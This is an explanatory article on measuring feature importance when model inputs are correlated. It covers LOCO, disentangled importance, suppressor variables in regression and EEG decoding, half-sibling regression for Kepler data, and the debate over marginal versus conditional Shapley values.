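In simulations with 10,000 observations, Verdinelli and Wasserman estimated the decorrelated score with random forests. Across four examples, their confidence intervals contained the true value 75%, 0%, 21% and 5% of the time. When they instead assumed a partly linear model with interactions, the figures were 30%, 91%, 85% and 100%, so the better method still failed badly in the first example. For exact copies, the interval would be infinitely wide, which they consider appropriate because the data cannot determine the importance of one copy.

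Their later paper calls correcting for correlation "a Faustian bargain" and recommends a simpler adjustment: dividing LOCO by the part of the input's variance that the other inputs cannot predict. In a linear model, this also gives β², and it requires no predictions for unseen combinations of inputs. In nonlinear models, the result still depends somewhat on the correlation.

### Credit for every carrier of the signal

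Du and colleagues' Disentangled Feature Importance is designed to assign importance to every input that carries the signal. It converts the correlated inputs into independent hidden variables, measures the importance of each hidden variable, and distributes that importance among the inputs according to how strongly each input varies with the hidden variable.

One of the paper's simulations is simple enough to follow by hand. The target is Y = 5X1 + noise, and X2 does not appear in the equation but has a correlation of 0.8 with X1. (Eight further inputs are unrelated to everything and get zero.) The two inputs can be written in terms of independent variables Z1 and Z2 with variance 1:

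X1 = 0.894Z1 + 0.447Z2 and X2 = 0.447Z1 + 0.894Z2

Then 5X1 = 4.47Z1 + 2.24Z2, so Z1 contributes 20 units of variance and Z2 contributes 5. The squares of 0.894 and 0.447 are 0.8 and 0.2, and these are the shares used to divide each Z's contribution between X1 and X2. X1 gets 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17, and X2 gets 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8.

| Exact score when Y = 5X1 + noise | X1 | X2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
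| LOCO | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Decorrelated LOCO | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Disentangled importance | 17 | 8 | 25 |

The Shapley values are also 17 and 8. Shapley and disentangled scores always agree for two normally distributed inputs in a linear model, so any advantage of disentangling must come from more complicated cases or faster computation. When Du and colleagues estimated the scores with random forests from 2,000 observations, the decorrelated, Shapley and disentangled methods all gave X1 at least 16. The adjusted LOCO that Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend fell as the correlation rose, although in theory it should have stayed at 25. Verdinelli and Wasserman had found the same bias in forests and reduced it by fitting a linear regression first and then a forest to the residuals.

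The 8 units for X2 show that it reflects the signal, but not that the model needs it. This score also depends on how the analyst constructs the hidden variables. In the paper's example with exact copies, one hidden variable equals the common value and the other is idle, so each copy gets credit for the whole signal. The paper's formula for normal inputs treats the hidden variables symmetrically and gives each copy half. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is part of the score's definition and recommend reporting it.

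A study of HIV resistance to the antibody VRC01 applied the method to 611 virus samples with 832 features in 14 groups. The three highest-scoring groups were the sites where the antibody binds, sites that vary together with them, and features of the virus's attached sugars that affect this antibody. These groups are correlated, so leaving out one at a time could have made each look less important. The result suggests where the predictive information is, but does not establish which features make the virus resistant.

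### When an irrelevant input ranks first

Besides spreading credit across features, correlation can make irrelevant features score higher than relevant ones. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulated Y = X1 + X2 + noise, along with three other features that do not appear in the equation. All five features and the noise had variance 1. The correlation was 0.5 between X1 and X2 and 0.8 between every other pair of features. The researchers trained random forests on 1,000 observations and scored each feature by how much its splits reduced the squared error. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the three irrelevant features scored higher than both X1 and X2.

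This happens because each irrelevant feature resembles both X1 and X2, so it tracks their sum better than either does alone. Its correlation with Y is 0.80, compared with 0.75 for X1 or X2, so a tree that evaluates one feature at a time tends to select it. When X1 and X2 also had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the true features ranked first. A linear regression with enough data would give the irrelevant features zero weight in both cases.

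Again, whether the forest's ranking is wrong depends on the purpose. A clinic that could afford only one measurement should choose an irrelevant feature, which explains 64% of the variance on its own, over X1, which explains 56%. But the ranking is wrong if the goal is to identify the features in the equation, as it is for Fröhlich and colleagues.

Their remedy is to reweight the observations at each split so that the feature under consideration becomes independent of the others. Suppose X1 and X2 are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, they agree in 80% of cases, and Y = X1. Y then averages 0.2 when X2 = 0 and 0.8 when X2 = 1, although X2 is not in the equation. The method gives each observation the weight P(X2)/P(X2 | X1), which is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 if the features agree and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 if they disagree. After reweighting, all four combinations of X1 and X2 have equal total weight, so Y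 averages 0.5 whether X2 is 0 or 1.

Reweighting the observations to remove the correlation reduces the effective sample size, because a few unusual cases get large weights. In this example, 1,000 observations have an effective sample size of only 640, and stronger correlations would reduce it further. The method therefore limits the largest weights to keep the effective sample above a chosen size, which leaves some of the correlation in place.

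In a larger test with 100 features and little noise, X1 and X2 were again the true features, and one irrelevant feature had a correlation of 0.8 with both. The researchers measured how well the importance scores separated true from irrelevant features, with 1 as a perfect result. An ordinary forest got 0.417, exactly the result for a ranking that puts one irrelevant feature first and the two true ones next. With 5,000 observations, reweighting raised this to 0.656 for continuous features and 0.999 for discrete ones, with almost no change in accuracy on new data of the same kind. With 500 observations, reweighting raised it to 0.547 for continuous features and did not improve it for discrete ones.

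## Inputs that remove noise from other inputs

An input unrelated to the target can still improve a prediction if it measures something that disturbs another input. Breakfast was such an input in the glucose example. With continuous quantities and a linear model, the correction is a subtraction, and the formulas for two inputs show how much it improves the prediction.

### Subtracting a heartbeat

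Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG), but they also pick up the heart. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use this as the first of three examples. One channel contains the brain signal Y that the researchers want plus the heartbeat N. The other contains only the heartbeat:

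X1 = Y + N and X2 = N

Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, since X1 − X2 = Y. The best linear model therefore gives X1 a weight of 1 and X2 a weight of −1, which are equal in size even though X2 contains none of the signal.

Suppose the signal has variance 1, the heartbeat has variance 4, and the two are independent. The signal then makes up a fifth of the variance of X1, so X1 alone gives an R² of 0.2. The correlation between the channels is ρ = 2/√5 = 0.894. When r2 = 0, the R² formula for two inputs reduces to

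R² = r1² / (1 − ρ²)

which here is 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1. The gain depends only on how closely the two inputs are related. A correlation of 0.3 between them multiplies R² by 1.10, a correlation of 0.5 by 1.33, one of 0.7 by 1.96 and one of 0.9 by 5.26. For the two blood pressure readings, a high correlation made each input dispensable. Here it is what makes the second input useful.

A real second channel would have its own noise. Let X2 = N + E, where E is independent of everything else and has variance 1. The best combination is now X1 − 0.8X2, which reduces the noise variance from 4 to 0.8 and raises R² from 0.2 to 0.56. Subtracting all of X2 would remove the whole heartbeat but add all of E, leaving noise with a variance of 1.

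### An empty channel with twice the weight

In the second example of Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, a classifier has to distinguish two mental states, such as imagining moving the left hand or the right. Channel X1 averages 1.5 in one state and −1.5 in the other, while X2 averages 0 in both. Within each state, the noise in X1 has variance 1.02, the noise in X2 has variance 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. The optimal weights are proportional to (1, 2), so X2 gets twice the weight of X1 even though X2 on its own carries no information about the mental state.

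These weights follow from using X2 to predict the noise in X1. The slope of that prediction is the covariance divided by the variance of X2, or −0.30/0.15 = −2. When X2 is 0.1 above its average, the noise in X1 is on average 0.2 below zero, so subtracting the predicted noise means adding 2X2. The combination X1 + 2X2 has the same gap between the two states as X1 alone, but its noise variance is 1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42 instead of 1.02. If the two states are equally common, the share of misclassified trials falls from 6.9% to 1.0%.

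In the researchers' simulated data, the correlation with the mental state was 0.83 for X1, 0.04 for X2 and 0.92 for the combination. The true correlation for X2 is zero, so the 0.04 is sampling error. The R² formula gives the same correlation for the combination. The total variance of X1 is 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27, so r1 = 1.5/√3.27 = 0.83 and ρ = −0.30/√(3.27 × 0.15) = −0.43. Therefore R² = 0.688/(1 − 0.184) = 0.843, and its square root is 0.92.

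The factor of two is less dramatic than it looks, because it depends on the units. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the general ratio for this kind of problem:

w2 / w1 = −c × s1 / s2

Here s1 and s2 are the standard deviations of the noise in the two channels, and c is the correlation between the two noises. Recording X2 in units ten times as large makes s2 ten times smaller and the weight ten times larger. If both channels are rescaled to a total variance of 1, the ratio of the weights is −ρ, or 0.43 in this example. A pure noise channel paired with one informative channel can therefore never get the larger weight once both are standardised, but it can come close, as in the heartbeat example, where the standardised weights are 2.24 and −2.

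In the third example, the inputs are separated in time instead of space. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish brain activity evoked by a stimulus from background activity, using one measurement from before the stimulus and one from after it. The difference between the two measurements is informative because it removes slow fluctuations that affect both. The earlier measurement may therefore get a large weight, and a researcher who interpreted that weight as evidence of a response to the stimulus would conclude that the brain had responded before the stimulus occurred.

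### The same weights for a different reason

Large weights on two inputs can also mean that both carry information. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues point out that the same weights that cancel noise when inputs are correlated would combine separate evidence if the inputs were independent. The second example has a counterpart in which both channels are informative. Both average 0.5 in one state and −0.5 in the other, with independent noise of variance 0.14 in X1 and 0.07 in X2. X2 is more reliable, so it deserves more weight.

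| | Second channel removes noise | Both channels carry information |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of X1 in the two states | ±1.5 | ±0.5 |
| Averages of X2 in the two states | 0 | ±0.5 |
| Noise variances of X1 and X2 | 1.02 and 0.15 | 0.14 and 0.07 |
| Noise covariance | −0.30 | 0 |
| Correlation of X1 with the state | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Correlation of X2 with the state | 0 | 0.88 |
| Correlation of the best combination | 0.92 | 0.92 |
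| Log-odds of the first state | 7.14X1 + 14.29X2 | 7.14X1 + 14.29X2 |

The two models have the same formula and accuracy, but X2 is useless alone in one case and the better of the two channels in the other. The model alone is not enough to determine which case applies, but anyone with the recordings could find out by checking whether X2 differs between the two states.

The ambiguity arises because a set of weights has two jobs. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues describe it geometrically. To amplify the signal, the weights should point in the direction in which the signal appears across the channels. To suppress noise, they should be as close as possible to perpendicular to the directions of the strongest noise. The optimal weights are a compromise, and a single weight cannot be split into a part for each job. Its sign is no guide either, since X2 has a positive weight in both columns of the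 table. (The same researchers show how to convert the weights into an "activation pattern" of how strongly the signal appears in each channel, which is zero for X2 in the first column.)

### From clearing variates to suppressors

The idea is much older than brain decoding. According to Pandey and Elliott's *Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research* (2010), Mendershausen wrote in 1939 of "clearing variates", which are unrelated to the outcome but related to its predictors. Two years later, Horst divided the inputs of a regression into prediction variables and suppression variables, and the second term is the one that lasted.

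A written test of mechanical skill partly measures how fast people read. If reading speed has no bearing on the job, it adds noise to the mechanical score, and an employer can predict job performance better by also testing reading speed and subtracting a fraction of that score from the mechanical score. A slow reader with an average mechanical score is probably a better mechanic than a fast reader with the same score.

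*Graphical Views of Suppression and Multicollinearity in Multiple Linear Regression* (Friedman and Wall, 2005) summarises Horst's suppressor as an input that is uncorrelated with the outcome, is correlated with another input, and increases the explained variance. Statisticians now call this classical suppression. Horst expected suppressors to have negative weights in general, but this holds only when they are positively correlated with the input they correct. In the second EEG example, the correlation is negative and the weight is positive.

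A suppressor is easy to confuse with a mediator, an intermediate step between a cause and its effect, because researchers test for both by adding a variable to a regression and checking how the other weights change. Pandey and Elliott report the usual rule, which is that adding a mediator shrinks the weight of the earlier cause, while adding a suppressor makes the other weight larger or reverses its sign. In the drug example, the blood level is a mediator, and adding it shrank the weight of the dose from 1 to 0.

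### Negative and reciprocal suppression

Few real variables have exactly zero correlation with anything, and later writers extended the idea to inputs that are informative on their own. Lubin introduced negative suppression in 1957, and Darlington (1968) and Conger (1974) worked out the mathematics. It occurs when an input has a positive correlation with the target but a negative weight, as X2 did in the earlier example with r1 = 0.6, r2 = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, where its weight was −0.21. Adding X2 raises the weight of X1 from 0.6 to 0.79.

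If X2 predicted the target only because it correlates with X1, its correlation with the target would be 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, but it is only 0.50. Among cases with the same X1, those with a higher X2 therefore have a slightly lower target on average. Darlington interprets the negative sign to mean that X2 is strongly correlated with the error in X1.

Adding X2 to X1 improves the predictions only slightly, raising R² from 0.36 to 0.368. In a sample of 100 with exactly these correlations, the t-statistic for X2 would be −1.14, and a program that selects inputs by significance would drop it. Shieh (2006), in *Suppression Situations in Multiple Linear Regression*, shows more generally that the conditions for suppression differ from those for a significant test, so all standard stepwise procedures can miss suppression.

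Negative suppression can surprise even specialists. In *When Do Suppressor Effects Occur?*, Allison (2022) recalls telling a colleague that one input cannot raise the weight of another if all three correlations are positive, and then having to retract the claim. If the inputs have correlations of 0.40 and 0.20 with the target and 0.60 with each other, the first input's weight is 0.44, above its correlation of 0.40, and the second's is −0.06. When all three correlations are positive, the first input's weight exceeds its correlation with the target exactly when the second input's weight is negative.

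Reciprocal suppression, which Conger added in 1974, occurs when both inputs are positively correlated with the target but negatively with each other. If r1 = r2 = 0.4 and ρ = −0.3, each weight rises from 0.4 to 0.57, and R² is 0.46, more than the 0.16 + 0.16 that the two inputs explain separately. Reversing the scale of one input gives the same situation with different signs. Pandey and Elliott describe research on aggression among more than 4,000 undergraduates, in which shame and guilt were positively correlated but pointed in opposite directions. Shame had a weight of 0.10 on its own and 0.21 once guilt was included, while the weight of guilt went from −0.13 to −0.23. (One sentence of their account assigns the negative weights to shame, but the two-input formula fits the figures only if they belong to guilt, with a correlation of about 0.48 between the two.)

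Nazifi and Fadishei (2022), in *Supsim*, simulated an extreme case of reciprocal suppression, in which two inputs had correlations of 0.07 and −0.03 with the target and 0.994 with each other. Each input alone explains almost none of the variance in the target, but together they explain 99.7% of it, because almost all the information about the target is in the small difference between them.

### Definitions that disagree

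Conger proposed a general definition to cover all these cases. A variable is a suppressor for another if including it increases the other's weight, so a suppressor is "not defined by its own regression weight". For two standardised inputs, X2 is a suppressor of X1 if β1² > r1². In 1978 Velicer proposed a different test, which two inputs pass if they explain more together than the sum of what each explains separately, R² > r1² + r2². Shieh proves that every case that passes Velicer's test also passes Conger's, but not the reverse, and prefers Velicer's because it is symmetrical and easy to extend to many inputs.

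Friedman and Wall keep r1 and r2 fixed and vary the correlation between the inputs, which makes the disagreement easy to see. The table does this for r1 = 0.6 and r2 = 0.5, where r1² + r2² = 0.61. With these values, the correlation between the inputs can range from −0.39 to 0.99.

| ρ | Weight of X1 | Weight of X2 | R² | Conger | Velicer | Friedman and Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.87 | Suppression | Suppression | Enhancement |
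| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.41 | None | None | Redundancy |
| 0.90 | 0.79 | −0.21 | 0.37 | Suppression | None | Suppression |
| 0.99 | 5.28 | −4.72 | 0.80 | Suppression | Suppression | Enhancement |

Redundancy covers the range from 0 to 0.83, and what Friedman and Wall call suppression covers only 0.83 to 0.98. Nazifi and Fadishei note that Friedman and Wall's scheme has no suppression range when r2 = 0, so Horst's original suppressor counts as enhancement.

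With three or more inputs, there is also a choice of baseline for judging whether an input's weight has risen. Tzelgov and Henik (1991), in *Suppression situations in psychological research*, distinguish absolute suppression, in which an input's weight rises above what it would be if that input were alone, from relative suppression, in which the weight rises when another input joins the model but stays below that level. Suppose an input has a weight of 0.5 alone, 0.2 after a second input joins and 0.3 after a third. The third input is a relative suppressor because it raises the first input's weight, but not above 0.5. A variable can therefore be a suppressor in one model and not in another. Ludlow and Klein (2014), in *Suppressor Variables*, accordingly distinguish variables that researchers test as suppressors from those that turn out to act as suppressors.

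All these definitions use only correlations, so meeting one does not show that an input removes noise. Suppose X1 is the severity of an illness, X2 is the dose of a drug that doctors give mostly to severe cases, and Y is a score for how badly the patient does. If the score rises by 0.79 for each unit of severity and falls by 0.21 for each unit of the drug, and severity and dose have a correlation of 0.9, then r1 is 0.6 and r2 is 0.5, as in the example of negative suppression. The drug lowers the score, but its dose is positively correlated with the score because sicker patients get more of it. The same correlations could arise if X1 and X2 were two symptoms of Y that shared a source of noise, and then changing X2 would not affect Y.

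Wilming and colleagues instead define a suppressor by its place in the causal graph. Their suppressor has no association with the target, and it and the target both influence another input, which is therefore a collider. Martin and Haufe argue that the older definitions partly contradict one another and in some cases only make sense for linear models. In their own version, a feature is a suppressor if a path that contains a collider connects it to the target, even if the feature is also informative in its own right. This covers cases in which X2 does not influence X1 directly, such as two electrodes that pick up the same disturbance:

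X2 ← disturbance → X1 ← Y

The graph-based definition covers the breakfast example and excludes the staircase switch, which influences the light directly. It also excludes the helpful drug, as long as severity and dose both act on the outcome and nothing else connects them to it. Applying the definition requires knowing the graph, whereas Conger's and Velicer's tests need only a table of correlations. The definition is also broad, because a feature may have a path with a collider without noticeably improving any prediction. *The Causal Structure of Suppressor Variables* (Kim, 2019) also starts from causal structure and links classical suppressors to instrumental variables, which economists use to estimate causal effects.

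### Correcting for age, light and a telescope

People in many fields routinely adjust measurements for known disturbances, such as the effect of age on blood pressure. If normal pressure were 100 plus half the patient's age, a reading of 140 would be 25 points above normal for a 30-year-old but only 5 for a 70-year-old.

Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting, weather and objects that block the view could be suppressors in images. For example, a program might judge whether a tomato is ripe from the brightness of its skin. An unripe tomato in dim light may have the same pixel values as a ripe one in bright light. The wall behind the tomato shows how much light there was, so a good program would also use the wall's pixels, although they carry no information about ripeness by themselves.

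The same reasoning applies to an untuned neuron, one whose firing does not depend on what an animal sees. If it shares random fluctuations with a neuron that does respond to the image, it has the same role as X2 in the heartbeat example, and a decoder that includes it will be more accurate. An experimenter who first discarded every untuned neuron would lose that gain.

Astronomers have built a method on this idea. The Kepler space telescope monitored 150,000 stars for the slight dimming caused by a planet passing in front of its star. The measurements were noisy, and *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the noise was similar for stars light years apart. Stars that far apart cannot affect each other's brightness during the observations, so the shared noise had to come from the telescope.

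*Removing systematic errors for exoplanet search via latent causes* (2015) introduced half-sibling regression, which predicts one star's brightness from the brightness of many others and subtracts the prediction. The measurements are called half-siblings because they share one cause, the telescope, but each has a second cause of its own, the star being measured. In the linear case, the method is the calculation from the second EEG example, where predicting X1 from X2 and subtracting the prediction gave X1 + 2X2. But half-sibling regression never uses the target, so it can be fitted without knowing which stars have planets.

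According to *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), the method requires that the other stars contain no information about the signal of the star under study. Otherwise, the regression would predict part of the planet's signal, and the subtraction would remove it along with the noise. *Half-sibling regression meets exoplanet imaging* (2022) applies the same rule to single pixels in direct images of planets. It models each pixel as the sum of a possible planet signal, systematic noise from the instrument and random noise, and uses knowledge of the optics to find other pixels that are causally independent of that pixel. The subtraction removes only the systematic noise, because the random noise in one pixel cannot be predicted from another.

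Kepler used four reaction wheels to point steadily. After a second one failed in 2013, the errors in its data were so much larger that they were a serious obstacle. The researchers combined their noise removal with models of planetary transits and a fast search of the light curves, and found 36 candidate planets, 21 of which astronomers later validated. These figures don't show how many candidates the search would have found without the noise removal.

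### How often suppressors occur

Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors "occur widely in real-world datasets", but there is little evidence on how often they occur, and much of it is based on the wider definitions of a suppressor.

*Contextualizing Statistical Suppression Within Pretest-Posttest Designs* comes closest to a count. It reviews 80 articles from several fields of psychology and adds 925 regression models fitted to a large clinical dataset. In both the review and the models, including a measurement from before the treatment or other change produced suppression in about 20% of instances. But the thesis counts as suppression any case in which adjusting for a variable strengthens or substantially changes an association. Few of these cases can involve an input with no information of its own, because scores before and after a treatment are usually related.

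Pandey and Elliott describe two examples. In a study of university administrators' salaries, level of education had a correlation of only 0.01 with salary, close to Horst's ideal. Adding it to the other predictors raised R² from 0.26 to 0.28 at public institutions and from 0.22 to 0.36 at private ones. The large gain at private institutions is possible only if the other predictors, such as age, explained more than a third of the variation in education. In a study of college students with disabilities, adding paid work experience raised a measure of fit for predicting employment from 0.13 to 0.46. This is weaker evidence of suppression, because we know only that experience was not a significant predictor by itself, and it could still have had a modest association with employment.

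Shahar, Soffer-Dudek and colleagues (2021), in *Mapping Statistical Suppression Situations Using Structural Equation Modeling*, looked for suppressors where they had reason to expect them. Among 303 students, dissociation (a feeling of detachment from oneself or one's surroundings) had a correlation of 0.10 with "flow", or absorption in an enjoyable task. After they removed the influence of the ability to focus, the correlation rose to 0.52. In a second dataset the expected change appeared but was not statistically significant, and in a third, on attention and anxiety, it did not appear. Focus is far from a classical suppressor, because it was strongly correlated with both dissociation and flow (−0.41 and 0.64) and removed variation from both.

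The formula for R² may explain why pure suppressors get little attention in questionnaire research. If a scale and its suppressor have a correlation of 0.3, adding the suppressor raises an R² of 0.09 to 0.099, a gain that few samples are large enough to detect. Sensors on the same instrument or body often have correlations of 0.9 or more, and a suppressor can then increase R² several-fold.

Measurement error also hides some cases of suppression, because it pulls correlations towards zero. Maassen and Bakker, in *Suppressor Variables in Path Models*, find suppression relatively likely in models that correct the suppressed variable for this error. Suppose the observed correlations are r1 = 0.4, r2 = 0.3 and ρ = 0.6, which give X2 a weight of 0.09. If 36% of the variance of X1 is measurement error, correcting for it raises r1 to 0.5 and ρ to 0.75. The weight of X2 becomes −0.17, so X2 counts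 as a suppressor only after the correction.

### Do noise channels really get large weights?

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues also simulated a larger problem, with 64 channels in a square grid. The signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and other noise 30%. Logistic regression gave large weights to channels in the upper right corner, where the distractor was present but the signal was not. Penalising large weights, as ridge and lasso do, did not prevent this. The weights in that corner were so stable over 100 simulated datasets that they would have passed a significance test.

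Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, object that such examples have unusually weak signals. They added an artificial signal to real noise, so that they knew which channels were informative. The noise came from electrodes implanted in the brain of one patient with epilepsy, who rested for five minutes with closed eyes. They had 38 channels after discarding faulty electrodes. They cut the recording into trials, labelled these A or B at random, and added a smooth pulse to the A trials. They varied the number of channels with a pulse from 2 to all 38, and the strength of the pulse from 1 to 8 times the standard deviation of the average B trial.

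They then trained two kinds of linear classifier and ranked the channels by the average size of their weights. The support vector machine looks for the widest gap between two classes, while sparse multiple kernel learning treats each channel as a group and favours solutions that use few groups. When the signal was weak, both ranked some empty channels too high, though sparse multiple kernel learning did so less often. These errors disappeared when the signal was strong, and in most settings an empty channel was unlikely to reach the top ten. The researchers conclude that weights can in some cases be trusted as a proxy for the signal. Testing each channel separately, the usual alternative, also produced false positives once the pulse was more than four times the noise.

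The study reasonably suggests that a weight map from a good recording may often be roughly right. The similarity between the support vector machine's channel weights and the true signal averaged 0.84, where 1 is perfect. But the study used the noise of a single patient, and the researchers did not vary how the noise was correlated between channels, which determines whether a noise channel is useful. They acknowledge this limit. They also placed the pulses without regard to the noise, so the design did not make any empty channel a particularly good record of the noise in an informative one.

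The top-ten measure is also least reassuring in the most realistic settings. According to Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda, 2 to 20% of channels typically respond to a given condition in real recordings of this type, which would be at most 8 of the 38. If a classifier gives every channel some weight, its top ten must then include at least two channels that don't respond. The favourable results were clearest when the signal was strong and spread over many channels.

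A strong signal also doesn't remove the reason for weighting a noise channel. In the second EEG example, doubling the gap between the two states would leave the optimal weights at 1 to 2, because the ratio −c × s1/s2 does not depend on the size of the signal. But the benefit of using X2 would shrink. With averages of ±3, X1 alone would misclassify only about 0.15% of trials, so a classifier could ignore X2 with almost no loss of accuracy. The classifiers in the 2018 study had 38,038 features, one for each millisecond in each channel, and only 116 trials. With so little data they could not have learned the optimal weights, and their weights probably followed the average difference between A and B trials instead. If so, a better-trained classifier might put more weight on empty channels in the same recordings.

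## What importance scores report when inputs are correlated

LOCO measures an input's importance by fitting a second model without it. This is slow when there are many inputs, and people often want to understand the model they already have. Many importance scores therefore keep the original model and remove the information in one input. The model can't run without a value for that input, so the analyst substitutes values from other cases and averages the results. When inputs are correlated, the score depends on which cases supply those values.

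### Filling the empty field

Suppose a linear model uses blood pressure readings from both arms, and an analyst wants to remove the right-arm reading by replacing its value. Marginal removal draws the replacement from any patient, while conditional removal draws it from patients with the same left-arm reading. Many papers call marginal removal "interventional" and conditional removal "observational". "Marginal" refers only to where the replacements come from, and a marginal score can credit an input that has no marginal association with the target.

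Permutation importance, which Breiman proposed in 2001, uses marginal removal. The analyst shuffles one column, runs the finished model again and records how much the error rises. For a least-squares model, the mean squared error rises by 2β² times the input's variance, where β is the input's weight. In the earlier example, where the readings had a correlation of 0.9, each arm had a weight of 0.316, so each arm's permutation importance is 0.20.

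Shuffling creates unrealistic patients, with the same unlikely pairs of readings as in the decorrelated LOCO. A linear model extends its line to these pairs, but a forest or a neural network had no training data there, so its output may depend mostly on accidents of fitting. *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, a 2021 paper by Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, states the objection in its title, and its subtitle adds that variable importance requires "at least one more model". That model could be fitted without the input, as in LOCO, or could predict the input from the others to supply realistic replacements.

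In 2008, Strobl and colleagues proposed a conditional version for random forests, which shuffles an input only among cases with similar values of the inputs it is correlated with. In an ideal version, each arm's score would be 2β² times the variance that the other arm cannot predict, or 2 × 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.038. That is twice its LOCO of 0.019, while the marginal score of 0.20 is twice the decorrelated LOCO. Choosing how to shuffle therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing between LOCO and decorrelated LOCO.

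### Credit for an input the model ignores

Shapley values apply the same choice to single predictions. Let v(S) be the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known and the analyst fills in the rest. With two inputs, X2 can join either first or second, and its Shapley value averages what it adds in the two cases:

φ2 = ½[v(X2) − v(none)] + ½[v(X1, X2) − v(X1)]

The Shapley values for all inputs add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) lists this among the four properties that only Shapley values satisfy together. The others are that interchangeable inputs get equal credit, that an input that adds nothing to any subset gets zero, and that the values for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of each game's values.

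The model f(x1, x2) = x1 does not use its second input. Both inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ.

| Known inputs | Average output, marginal removal | Average output, conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| X1 | x1 | x1 |
| X2 | 0 | ρx2 |
| both | x1 | x1 |

The two columns differ only in the third row. Someone who knows x2 can predict x1, and therefore the output, even though the model never reads x2. The marginal Shapley value of X2 is zero, and the conditional one is ½(ρx2 − 0) + ½(x1 − x1) = ρx2/2. If ρ is 0.9 and both readings are one standard deviation above average, the output is 1, and the conditional values are 0.55 for X1 and 0.45 for X2. In Janzing and colleagues' extreme case, X2 is an exact copy of a yes-or-no input X1, and X2 gets half the credit although the model ignores it.

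For any linear model, the marginal Shapley value of an input is its weight times its distance from its mean. With two standardised normal inputs, the conditional value of X1 is

φ1 = β1x1 + ½ρ(β2x1 − β1x2)

so it also depends on the value of X2. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) makes the same comparison for normal inputs in general: an input's score depends only on its own value when the inputs are independent, and correlation ends this separation.

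Exact copies also show what is awkward about marginal values. Earlier, the weights 0.6 and 0, 0.3 and 0.3, and 5.6 and −5 all gave the same predictions. For a patient with both readings at 1, the scores are:

| Model | Output | Marginal values of X1 and X2 | Conditional values of X1 and X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6X1 | 0.6 | 0.6 and 0 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| 0.3X1 + 0.3X2 | 0.6 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
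| 5.6X1 − 5X2 | 0.6 | 5.6 and −5 | 0.3 and 0.3 |

The three models give the same output for every patient who could exist. The conditional values depend only on those outputs, so they can't distinguish the formulas. The marginal values describe how each formula computes its output, including how it would behave on impossible patients.

### The dispute over Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee popularised these scores in 2017 with a method and software package called SHAP. They defined the scores with conditional removal but approximated them with marginal removal, which is easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that trying to improve it was a mistake because marginal removal was already correct.

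Their argument is about changes to the model's input, not to the world. Suppose someone types in fixed values for some inputs and lets the others vary. Marginal removal computes the resulting average output, E[f(xS, Xrest)], where Xrest follows its ordinary distribution. The other inputs stay correlated with one another but not with the fixed inputs. Conditional removal also shifts the distribution of the other inputs to match the fixed values, so it mixes an input's effect on the output with the information it carries about the other inputs.

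Conditional values can credit an ignored input without breaking the rule that an input that adds nothing gets zero. As Janzing and colleagues point out, the rule applies to v, and v changes when X2 becomes known. Conditional values do violate Sundararajan and Najmi's stricter Dummy axiom, which requires a zero whenever the function itself ignores the input.

Janzing and colleagues also tested both versions on linear functions, using simulated data and smartphone motion data. They took the weight times the input's distance from its mean as the correct answer, and marginal values came closer to it. For a linear function, that product is the marginal Shapley value, so the experiment can show how far the two versions diverge but not which is preferable.

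One argument for conditional values is that they avoid inputs like the impossible patients. According to Chen and colleagues, Frye and colleagues object that marginal removal evaluates the model on "impossible data points". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a similar position from Aas, Jullum and Løland, who expect marginal values in risk management to be implausibly large when inputs are highly correlated. The 5.6 and −5 in the last table are examples.

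Chen and colleagues argue that each version suits a different purpose, and support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on a large set of loans to predict default. They then replaced as many as ten of each applicant's features with their means, starting with the features that had the highest Shapley values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when they chose the order by marginal Shapley values. This had to happen with a linear score, because a feature's marginal Shapley value equals the drop in the score when that feature is set to its mean.

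The second experiment used the simulated drug response, in which 40 of 1,000 genes were causal. With a lasso model, ranking genes by conditional values found more of the 40 at each point in the list than ranking by marginal values. The lasso tends to choose one gene from a correlated group, and conditional values spread the credit back over the group. Marginal values did about as well with an elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties and can spread the credit itself. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional values took six hours on a laptop.

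An analyst may even want to give credit to features the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional values gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input, because it is correlated with the inputs. If a lender removes a protected attribute but its model still relies on close substitutes, conditional values could reveal this, although Chen and colleagues note that checking the correlations directly would also work.

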